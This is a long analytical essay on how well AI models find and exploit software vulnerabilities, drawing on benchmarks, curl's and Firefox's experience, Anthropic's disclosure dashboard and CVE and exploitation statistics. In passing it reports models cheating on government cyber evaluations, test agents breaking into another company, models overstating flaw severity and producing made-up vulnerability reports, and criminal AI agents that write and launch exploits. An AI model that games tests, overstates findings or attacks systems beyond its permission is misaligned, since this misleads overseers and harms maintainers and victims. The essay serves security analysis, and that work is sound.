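Forescout, a security company that sells its own AI tools, tested 50 models in 2025 on finding flaws in short pieces of code and writing exploits for simple faulty programs. More than half failed at finding flaws, and 93 per cent failed at writing exploits. In 2026 it repeated the tasks with eight newer models. All eight found both flaws, four wrote the easier exploit, and two, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also wrote the harder one.

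Forescout's comparison overstates a year's progress because the 50 earlier models included weak ones sold on criminal forums, while the eight newer ones were successors to the best performers of 2025 and others that had scored well elsewhere. The best commercial models of 2025 had already found one of the two flaws and partly explained the other. The comparison is unfair to one newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which counts as a failure at exploit writing only because it refused to try.

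Forescout also tested the models on OpenNDS, a real program that shows the login page on many public Wi-Fi networks. The researchers took an old version, removed some of the easier flaws and asked each model five times for a critical flaw that would let a stranger run commands. Five of the 40 runs succeeded, and 28 reported flaws that did not exist or that nobody could exploit. Kimi K2.5, which had written both exploits, was wrong all five times. Performance on textbook exercises poorly predicted whether a model could find flaws in real software.

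One of Opus 4.6's successes, however, was a previously unknown flaw that Forescout's own researchers had missed when they examined the program by hand. Forescout then ran a more elaborate set-up on the latest version. It produced 72 alerts, which automatic checks cut to two real flaws, both new. A customised version of the same method found another, bringing the total to four. OpenNDS is the kind of ordinary software Hotz seems to have had in mind, and it did contain undiscovered flaws. But skilled researchers had missed one of them, so "not that hard" is too simple even there.

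### How the tests mislead

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer measure how good they are. Saturation makes the strongest models look less dangerous than they are and makes rival models look more alike. In May, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest puzzles on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed its limit on computing. That limit is 2.5 million tokens per attempt, compared with 100 million on the ranges, and it also makes the scores understate what the models can do. AISI keeps the limit because scores without it are too high to measure a trend.

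CyberGym has a similar ceiling. Epoch AI found that about five per cent of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so a perfect model would score about 95 per cent. The instructions also do not make clear that the model must use the flaw described, and the leading models crash more than 95 per cent of the programs when any flaw counts. A gap of a few points between two leading models may only reflect how each interpreted the instructions.

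Irregular built its FrontierCyber benchmark partly to avoid this problem. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that the targets are real phones, databases and online services with their normal defences, and that Irregular plants no flaws. Nobody knows beforehand how hard each target is, so Irregular can only estimate the difficulty roughly. It reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges but only 30 per cent of the "Medium" ones. The model solved none of the "Elite" challenges, so the benchmark can still measure improvement. The zero-days it found during the tests included one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. That is better evidence of whether models can find new flaws in real software than any puzzle score.

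By contrast, remembered answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. Many tests use flaws with published write-ups, and a model that has read one can repeat it without working anything out. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100 to 39 per cent when OpenAI switched to recent flaws, which suggests the effect could be large, although the newer flaws may also have been harder. XBOW's applications and Forescout's short exercises were also public. Memory inflates estimates of how well a model finds new flaws much more than estimates of how well it attacks machines that have not been updated, because a remembered exploit works on those machines as well as a new one.

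Cheating also inflates scores, because a model that gets the flag by a shortcut its testers did not intend receives credit for an attack it did not carry out. AISI announced in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Tests without defenders also make models look more dangerous. An intruder on a real network has to avoid detection throughout the attack, and models have improved less at that than at breaking in. In short tests by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but it succeeded at evading detection 52 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for its predecessor. This supports Hutchins's view that defenders can catch an attacker who arrives with a zero-day. In the median run on Zero Energy, a security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice the attack.

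How much a test without defenders differs from a real attack depends on the victim. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves break into some share of British companies' networks, Help Net Security reports. Unlike a bank, the forty libraries that never installed the booking program's update almost certainly have no one watching their networks at night, so a test without defenders is fairly realistic for them.

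## What maintainers and bug bounties report

Most of the figures quoted in this dispute come from AI companies, security vendors and government testers. Maintainers can better judge whether a reported flaw matters because they know how people use their code. A confirmed vulnerability is a reported flaw that maintainers accept as a security problem.

Two projects have published detailed records that seem to conflict. The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program, accepted one minor vulnerability from Mythos Preview's first scan of their code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox.

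### curl's bounty

curl moves data over the internet for other programs, and its developers estimate that about thirty billion copies are installed, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who founded the project and still leads it, publishes its security figures on his blog, in posts such as *The pressure*.

In April 2019 curl began a bug bounty on HackerOne, funded by the Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies pay into. By the time curl's bounty ended on 31 January 2026, it had paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. In earlier years more than 15 per cent of the reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5 per cent were. Stenberg mainly blames what he calls AI slop, meaning chatbot-generated reports of flaws that didn't exist. He also complains of people who twisted whatever they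 had found into something critical. Disproving each report took time, and he ended the payments to remove the incentive for "made up lies".

The size of the rewards helps explain the slop. At a 15 per cent success rate, the average report earned its sender about $170, and at 5 per cent it earned less than $60. That is poor pay for a day of expert work, but it may tempt someone who has spent ten minutes pasting a chatbot's answer into a form. Hotz is right that curl paid badly for skilled work. But money can't be the whole explanation, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and saw no such rise in 2025, according to figures HackerOne gave Stenberg.

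Reports fell sharply in February, when curl had also moved its reporting to GitHub. On 1 March it went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports, and the number rose again. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the rate was about double that of 2025, with 15 to 16 per cent of reports confirmed. Nearly all the reporters were still using AI, but they were now mostly describing real problems. When he asked on social media whether others saw the same thing, maintainers of more than two dozen projects, including the Linux kernel, Git and Ruby, said they did. People with nothing unusual to report were less likely to answer, so the replies can't be used to judge how common the change was.

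### Three results from Anthropic

Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Someone else who had the model scanned curl for him instead and sent him the results on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and produced five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives.

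Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the hype around Mythos "was primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more, or subtler, flaws than the AI tools he had already used. Those tools, from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to between two and three hundred fixes over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that they had already found the easier bugs, so comparing the number of bugs found would be unfair to Mythos. He also said that Mythos may do better on programs other than curl.

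His verdict was about Anthropic's claim that Mythos stood apart from other models. In the same post he wrote that all modern models are good at finding flaws, and that projects that don't use them give attackers time to find the flaws first. He therefore agrees with Hotz about the marketing but is much more worried than Hotz about what attackers can do with AI.

Anthropic had a far better result in September, when Luna Tong, who works there, reported a curl flaw found with OSS Scanner, the company's new service for searching open-source projects. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl's team had rated high severity. If someone used curl to upload a file to a malicious server, the server could make curl use memory it had already released and, in the worst case, run the attacker's commands on the user's computer. Stenberg thinks a real attack would most likely just crash curl, because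 so many conditions have to be met. The team still brought its next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October, and also fixed 21 less severe vulnerabilities in it.

The September flaw was a memory error in the code that handles HTTP/2, a common web protocol. The May scan had supposedly covered that code, and it had found no memory errors anywhere in curl. If the mistake was already there in May, the scan missed it. One scan that finds little is thus weak evidence that little is left, whichever model does the scanning. (Anthropic does not seem to say which model OSS Scanner uses, so nobody outside can credit the September find to Mythos.)

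The third result came on 5 November, in an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic had rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that the curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining report was backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

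Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) described a real problem, but only 11 per cent described a vulnerability. Suppose the library's booking program crashes when a librarian types a 200-character book title at her own desk. The crash is worth fixing, but an outsider gains nothing from it, so it is a bug and not a vulnerability. Stenberg says that models find many such problems in curl by combining its options in ways that no real application would. The curl project had also recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the 11 per cent figure.

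By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as its bounty had paid for in nearly seven years.

### Firefox

Mozilla announced in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026).

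Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month through 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Outsiders reported 41 of the April bugs. Mozilla found the 271 and another 111 itself. Of the 111, it found roughly a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by older methods such as fuzzing.

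A high rating means that an attacker could trigger the flaw through something users normally do, such as opening a web page, not that anyone has a working attack. Mozilla usually infers the rating from the type of crash, without trying to write an exploit, and assumes that any such flaw could be exploited with enough effort. Firefox's defences usually stop an attacker who has only one such flaw.

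Mozilla published a dozen of the bug reports early so that others could judge them. One flaw was 15 years old and another was 20. A third resembled the flaw in the library program. A web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows could overflow the space Firefox used to store a number, and fuzzers had missed this for years. Some of the flaws let an attacker escape the sandbox, a kind of flaw that fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding.

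These figures cannot be compared with curl's five out of 45. Mozilla ran the search itself, and its harness dismissed any suspected flaw that the model could not reproduce with a working test. The 271 flaws that remained show that Firefox had many to find, but working out how often the model was wrong would also require the number dismissed.

### Why the two records differ

Firefox is far larger than curl. Its size depends on what one counts, but at 20 million lines of code, 271 flaws come to about 14 per million lines. At that rate, we would expect two or three in a program of curl's size, and chance alone would produce one or none nearly a third of the time. The May result is therefore much less of a contradiction than it looks.

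curl had also been through months of scanning with several AI tools before Mythos Preview saw it. Mozilla had tried earlier models, such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms to use widely. Its large-scale search began only after Anthropic sent it a first batch of flaws in February, so most of what an AI could find in Firefox was still there.

The effort also differed. An outsider scanned curl once, while Mozilla's own engineers ran many copies of the model in parallel on files they had picked, and more than 100 people contributed code to the repairs. Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws for Firefox 150 as it had for Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits both the better model and its own improvements to the harness, so the increase is not due to the model alone.

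Mozilla and curl define vulnerabilities differently. Mozilla counts certain kinds of memory error as vulnerabilities even if nobody knows how to exploit them, whereas curl counts a bug only if it could plausibly hurt a real user. Both rules suit the software. A browser runs code from every website its user visits, so an attacker controls much of what happens inside it, while curl mostly does what the application around it requests. Accepting a flaw as a vulnerability also takes more work at curl, which writes a separate advisory for each one it confirms, whereas Mozilla put 316 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150 into just three CVE entries. Some of the 36 reports that curl called ordinary bugs would probably have counted as vulnerabilities at Mozilla, though it is hard to say how many.

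### From raw findings to patches

Besides its partners' searches, Anthropic has run its own search of open-source software, and it publishes the totals on a dashboard. Some of the May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list. The figure of 1,129 reports sent without an outside check comes from Anthropic's own update that month, and the other May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and include findings by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

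| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Even fewer findings are public. Patrick Garrity tracks the project for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 126 published CVE entries by the middle of the year, about half a per cent of the 23,019 findings. By November there were 230 CVE entries, not all of them public yet, or 0.6 per cent of the larger total. Maintainers had also issued 503 advisories through GitHub, where many of these projects keep their code, and some flaws have both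 an advisory and a CVE entry.

Sceptics can read the table as proof that nearly all the findings were worthless, but it doesn't say that. By November 37,337 findings had no known patch, and they had stalled at different points:

| Where the finding stood on 2 November | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No outside check and no report to maintainers | 28,365 | 76% |
| Reported, but no known patch | 4,458 | 12% |
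| Judged real by a firm, but not reported | 4,147 | 11% |
| Rejected by a firm | 367 | 1% |

(The arithmetic assumes that no firm had checked the findings Anthropic sent straight to maintainers.)

Known false claims therefore explain about one per cent of the loss. Unfinished work explains most of the rest, although some of the 4,147 were flaws that others had already reported. The main uncertainty is the 28,365 findings that nobody outside Anthropic has examined. The firms judged 94 per cent of what they checked to be real, but Anthropic sent them the findings it thought most serious. Echo, a security company cited by Help Net Security, warned in the summer that the sample was unlikely to be random, so the share of real flaws may well be lower among the unexamined findings.

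"Real" is also a generous category, which according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix, for instance because no attacker could normally reach the faulty code. The 94 per cent is therefore closer in meaning to curl's 91 per cent, the share of reports that pointed to any real problem, than to its 11 per cent. The number of vulnerabilities among all 5,087 reported findings depends heavily on who decides what counts. It would be about 4,800 at the firms' rate and about 565 at curl's, though the second figure is probably too low, because curl is strict and OSS Scanner had sent it almost nothing but minor flaws.

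Garrity (2026) also doubts the firms' figures because he suspects double counting. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, published in early September, he found more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202) in Anthropic's public ledger. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and files a new one. But he was right to suspect double counting, since in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of others it had reported.

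### Slow repairs

In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and that it was a big problem that Anthropic would not release the details. In May, Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy gives maintainers, some fixes are made without an announcement and so are missing from its count, and maintainers were overloaded.

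The first reason no longer applies, because the 90 days for every report sent by 22 May had run out by the end of August. Even if all 629 patches known in November had gone to those 1,596 reports, about 60 per cent of the reports would still have had no known fix after more than five months. Anthropic's statement that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average can mislead, because that average leaves out flaws that have not been patched.

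Maintainers may have fixed some bugs quietly, but there is good evidence that they are overloaded. Several told Anthropic so, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Maintainers had acknowledged 91 per cent of its reports by May but only 71 per cent by November. Between those dates the models produced about 91 new findings a day, Anthropic reported about 21 a day, and maintainers patched about three. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated that clearing the backlog would take 2.4 years, and the backlog has grown since.

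Delayed reporting also wastes correct findings. Garrity found that the ledger listed 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Organisations fix flaws in their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in one release, and Anthropic says business customers used its Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Stenberg works on curl full time, which few open-source maintainers can do, and he still described the project as struggling to survive. In July, curl refused all vulnerability reports so its maintainers could rest. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that outsiders will help with the work. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them.

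### How severe the flaws are

Anthropic's April announcement emphasised the severity of the flaws its model reported. Anthropic's contractors usually agreed with the model's severity ratings in the 198 reports they checked. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this held for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

The model's severity ratings were only partly confirmed. By 22 May reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found 90.6 per cent of them real, but kept the high or critical rating for only 62.4 per cent. Maintainers have lowered the model's ratings further. Help Net Security compared ratings for 27 flaws with their CVE entries and found that only one of the eight the model had rated critical was still rated critical. In Garrity's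 September comparison, the model had rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical, and maintainers agreed for only 51.3 per cent.

One of the failed critical ratings was for a flaw in Temporal, a program that coordinates tasks across many computers. The model's report described an attacker taking control of other users' work, but Temporal's maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would first need a privileged password that only the system's own components hold. Someone reading the code can see what a flaw makes possible, but it is much harder to see how an outsider would get into a position to use it. The contractors in April may have agreed with the model so often because they, too, lacked the maintainers' knowledge of how people run the software.

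The model thus overstated severity quite consistently, but even the maintainers agreed with about half its serious ratings. If the same were true of all 6,202 open-source flaws it had rated high or critical by May, roughly 3,000 would keep that rating.

### Looking without being paid

curl's experience bears directly on Hotz's claim that people don't look for flaws because it doesn't pay. curl stopped paying, and within two months it was getting twice as many reports as the year before, with a confirmed share at least three times as high. It went from about one confirmed vulnerability a month under the bounty to nearly eight a month in 2026. Low pay clearly wasn't the only thing keeping people away.

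Better models are the most likely explanation, because they made searching take so little effort that people would do it without pay. This fits a looser version of Hotz's argument, in which people weigh the reward against the effort. He proposed raising the reward by making hacking legal, but AI companies lowered the effort instead. The increase also supports his view that many flaws remained to be found, since even curl had dozens after decades of testing, though nearly all were minor. The comparison is also imperfect, because reporters who get no money from curl may still gain from the work. Some want public credit, and some work for companies that sell scanners.

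Paid programmes also received more reports. Wordfence, which protects WordPress sites and pays for flaws found in WordPress software, asks researchers whether they used AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share who said yes rose from 16 per cent in late November 2025 to about 66 per cent by the spring. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* reports 46,947 submissions across HackerOne's whole platform in March 2026, up 76 per cent in a year. About a quarter were valid, a higher share than curl's, though these programmes cover very different software.

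The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions in the spring. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the programme had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80 per cent going to people who found flaws and 20 per cent to support repairs. HackerOne said this balance had to change because AI was speeding up discovery. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) adds that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March.

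Google paid researchers $17.1 million in 2025, according to TechRadar, more than eleven times what the Internet Bug Bounty had paid in its whole history. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* describes changes Google made in 2026, including lower payouts for Chrome, a narrower programme for the Linux kernel, and more emphasis on flaws that AI tools have trouble finding. The top Android prize rose to $1.5 million, for an attack that takes over a Pixel phone's security chip without the owner touching anything and stays in place afterwards. A full attack on Chrome can still earn up to $250,000. Google acknowledged that a single report may now earn less, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, but said the programmes remained a priority.

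If a bounty falls because the work has become easier, Google's changes suggest that single flaws are now easy to find, while complete attacks on well-defended devices remain hard. Hotz's proposal to pay more people to look for flaws made sense when too few were looking, but it is now out of date. The Internet Bug Bounty paused because open-source projects could not fix the flaws people were already finding.

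## What disclosure and exploitation records show

If AI has made flaws easier to find and exploit, attackers should by now be using more of them. Security companies and governments list the flaws they have caught attackers using, and comparing those lists with the CVE catalogue gives a rough check.

### The rise in disclosures

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, forecasts the number of new CVE entries each year. FIRST counted 49,972 in 2025 and in February expected about 59,000 for 2026, though it thought 100,000 was possible (Computer Weekly, *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, 2026). In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). CISA reported in September that the year's total had already passed 67,000, and experts were projecting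 96,000 (Greig, *Google*, 2026). The total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026).

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google's threat intelligence group, covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. The group counted 5,045 new entries in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). These figures imply about 61,000 entries over those eight months. Reaching 100,000 by mid-November would have taken at least 15,000 a month from September, so disclosure was still speeding up in the autumn.

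Some of the largest software makers fixed record numbers of flaws. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. One Chrome update fixed 433, up from 11 in an equivalent update the year before. Google had found 401 of the 433 itself.

Trackers disagree about the exact total. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries on the afternoon of 13 November, but the website CVE.ICU had only 97,664 the next morning. The total depends on whether a tracker includes withdrawn entries, and whether it counts entries numbered in 2025 but published in 2026 under the earlier or later year. CVE.ICU's total for 2025, 48,150, is also lower than FIRST's, so the count roughly doubled whichever tracker one uses.

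A bigger problem is that one entry can cover many flaws, as some of Mozilla's do. Companies that run cloud services often fix flaws on their own computers without requesting an entry, so the catalogue leaves out many flaws. AI probably found a good share of these.

The count also rises for other reasons. FIRST's forecasters point out that GitHub and VulnCheck have started cataloguing more flaws and have added old ones that nobody had recorded. The amount of software grows every year, and some open-source projects are getting serious security attention for the first time. The count often dips only because the people who process reports are on holiday or ill.

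Nobody can say precisely how much of the rise is due to AI, because CVE entries have no standard label for flaws found with it. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 entries by 9 November, less than half a per cent of the year's total. Most of the new entries therefore come from other people using many different tools, which fits the evidence that cheaper models can find flaws too.

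### Two rates of exploitation

Attackers appear to exploit very few disclosed vulnerabilities. Google found that, by the end of August, they had exploited 0.23 per cent of those disclosed in 2026. Garrity's VulnCheck report on the first half of the year gives 1.4 per cent, about six times as high. The two companies monitor different things and count exploitation differently.

Google Threat Intelligence Group combines its own research with public reports it considers reliable, and revises its figures as past incidents come to light. VulnCheck draws on a wider range of sources. It added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws between January and June, and 79 organisations were the first to report at least one of them. Patchstack, which protects WordPress sites, was the first to report 70. A third of the 495 were in software for managing websites, mostly WordPress plug-ins, and Google's investigators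 probably see few attacks on small websites.

VulnCheck also runs decoys, real vulnerable machines that it leaves on the internet to see who attacks them. The decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, only 12 of which were on CISA's official list of exploited flaws. An attack on a decoy proves that somebody tried to use the flaw, but not that anyone was harmed. Real attacks can also go unrecorded. If a thief used the booking program's flaw against three libraries that nobody monitors, the flaw would not appear on any of these lists.

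VulnCheck calculated the 1.4 per cent by dividing the 495 flaws by the roughly 35,000 published in the same six months. But 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year, so the result is not the chance that attackers will use a newly published flaw.

The finding that sceptics quote most comes from Garrity, who collected 1,061 flaws that people had found with help from AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. Only one of the 14 was among the flaws he traced to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. He concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely to attract attackers than others. But with only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.2 per cent.

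The comparison is also uneven because many of the AI-found flaws must have been fairly new, while the general rate includes attacks on flaws that had been public for years. VulnCheck's figures imply that, by the end of June, attackers had exploited between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the flaws published in the first half of 2026. Attackers were somewhat more likely than that to exploit the AI-found flaws, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

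Google's data show a similar pattern. Half of the flaws that its researchers thought AI had probably found would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. Google rated 39 per cent of the flaws probably found by AI as low-risk, compared with 69 per cent of the others. Its researchers attribute most of the difference to people choosing to use AI to search important infrastructure, which attackers also want to break into.

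### Which attacks increased

The table uses Google's figures for a comparison with 2025. Its N-day row is the difference between the two rows above it. The figures for exploited flaws and zero-days come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), and the numbers of entries are approximate.

| Monthly average | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
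|---|---|---|
| New CVE entries | 4,000 | 7,600 |
| Flaws that attackers exploited | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days among them | 8 | 11 |
| N-days among them | 2.5 | 7 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

Attackers used about 70 per cent more flaws a month than in 2025, while disclosures rose about 90 per cent. Sceptics can still say that exploitation has not kept pace with discovery, but it has risen. In July it was reasonable to say that it had not. CISA's list had shown no increase, and Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said the numbers did not "back up the doom and gloom prophets". Garrity also found that attackers had exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in 2024 and 2025.

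The last row is the most worrying. Excluding high-risk flaws, attackers exploited about eight flaws a month in both years of Google's data, so the whole increase was in the flaws that Google considers most dangerous, those that attackers can use reliably and often on a wide scale. High-risk flaws are still only about 3 per cent of disclosures, but ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that the number disclosed each month rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

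Google's researchers say that zero-day exploitation rose only marginally. The monthly average rose from 8 to 11, or nearly 40 per cent, but that increase depends heavily on August, when the count jumped to 22. The other seven months averaged about nine. The researchers warn that a single campaign or a big batch of disclosures from one company can swing monthly counts this small.

N-days account for about 60 per cent of the growth. Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse a patch and build an exploit from it than to discover a new vulnerability. Anthropic's June study showed that a model could build an exploit from a patch in hours.

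Attacks did not roughly double when the supply of flaws did, so something other than a shortage of flaws was holding most attackers back. They may have lacked the labour to write exploits, or they may already have had enough ways in. This supports Elze's view that attackers were never short of flaws, but it is less reassuring if the limit was labour, since models are now taking over that work.

### The May 2026 exploit

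In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent criminal groups were planning to attack many victims at once. One of their programs could get past two-factor authentication (a second login check after the password, such as a code from a phone) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser.

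Google inferred from the way the program was written that AI had been involved. The program had many tutorial-style explanatory comments, detailed help menus, a tidy textbook layout, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google had "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit, though it did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

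This is good evidence that a model wrote the program, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A criminal who spotted the flaw by reading the code could have asked a chatbot to write the program, and it would have had the same comments. The best evidence that a model found the flaw is that language models are good at finding flaws of this type. Everyone was supposed to pass the second check, but a developer had written an exception that trusted something it should not have. It is as if the library's program asked librarians for a phone code but skipped this step whenever a request appeared to come from the front desk. Fuzzers rarely catch logic flaws like this, but a reader who compared the rule with the exception might.

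A careful person might have noticed this flaw too, so Hotz could fairly cite it as an example of his point. The flaw is also evidence against the idea that ordinary criminals have no use for zero-days.

The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, but only for attackers who already had a valid password. Criminals buy stolen passwords in bulk, and two-factor authentication protects people whose passwords have leaked. The exploit mainly endangered people who had followed the standard advice to turn on this protection.

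Google told the software's maker, which issued a patch. Google said its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that mistakes in the criminals' program had probably interfered with its use anyway. The case is evidence that criminals were trying to use AI this way in spring 2026, but not that they had succeeded.

### A flaw that an AI agent reported

BeyondTrust makes software that lets support staff control other people's computers remotely. An AI research agent built by Hacktron found a flaw in it that let attackers run commands without logging in. Greig reports that one group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week. The attackers gained greater privileges, copied data and installed more malicious software, including programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's machine.

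The defenders were the ones using AI in this case. Before language models existed, skilled people could already turn a disclosure into an attack in four days, so the speed doesn't show that the attackers used AI. The case does show that discovery can lead to harm even when the discoverer means well. Perhaps nobody knew about the flaw before it was disclosed, but afterwards six groups were using it against customers who had not yet updated.

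Rescorla doubted that such a report does more good than harm. The answer depends on whether an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw first. If one had, every BeyondTrust customer would have been exposed, with no fix and no warning. But if nobody else would have found it for ten years, reporting it made matters worse in the short run. If AI makes rediscovery more common, attackers are more likely to find a flaw that goes unreported.

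### Attacks run by agents

Later cases involve AI in the attack itself. In August, somebody combined two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, to attack hundreds of organisations four days after the flaws were disclosed. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026) reports that a language model probably helped, according to the monitoring company GreyNoise.

In November Google described an operation that seems to need no human between the patch and the attack. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found a server the operator had left open to the internet. The server ran a group of AI agents that compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw it fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. A comment in Russian described the system as a pilot, and the operator was apparently interested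 in French media, entertainment and education websites.

The server also held data stolen from victims, but it is unclear whether the agents stole it, because the server held password-guessing scripts too. Web applications are also easier targets than the browsers and operating systems in Anthropic's tests. Even so, someone was using the method in real attacks five months after Anthropic had tried it in a laboratory.

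The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing security, against banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies since at least August. Google says such tools "trade stealth for velocity", which supports Hutchins's view that defenders can catch intruders who are in a hurry. AI companies have also had accidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face.

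After the PHP patches of 21 October, hundreds of AI-written exploits that did not work appeared online, much as Intel 471 had predicted, and defenders had to spend time checking each one.

*CTO at NCSC Summary*, by Whitehouse (2026), the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports that the centre looked at recent attacks by AI agents and found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The tools also gave attackers no ability that a typical criminal lacked. They did let attackers work faster and more persistently at little cost, using open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some of the attacks disabled services or gave the attackers a foothold.

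These findings don't fit Hotz's argument or Anthropic's April announcement very well, since both were about unknown flaws. They fit the argument about cost much better, since an attacker who pays almost nothing per attempt can try old flaws on everyone.

### The cost of patching

Disclosures cost defenders money even if no attack follows. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

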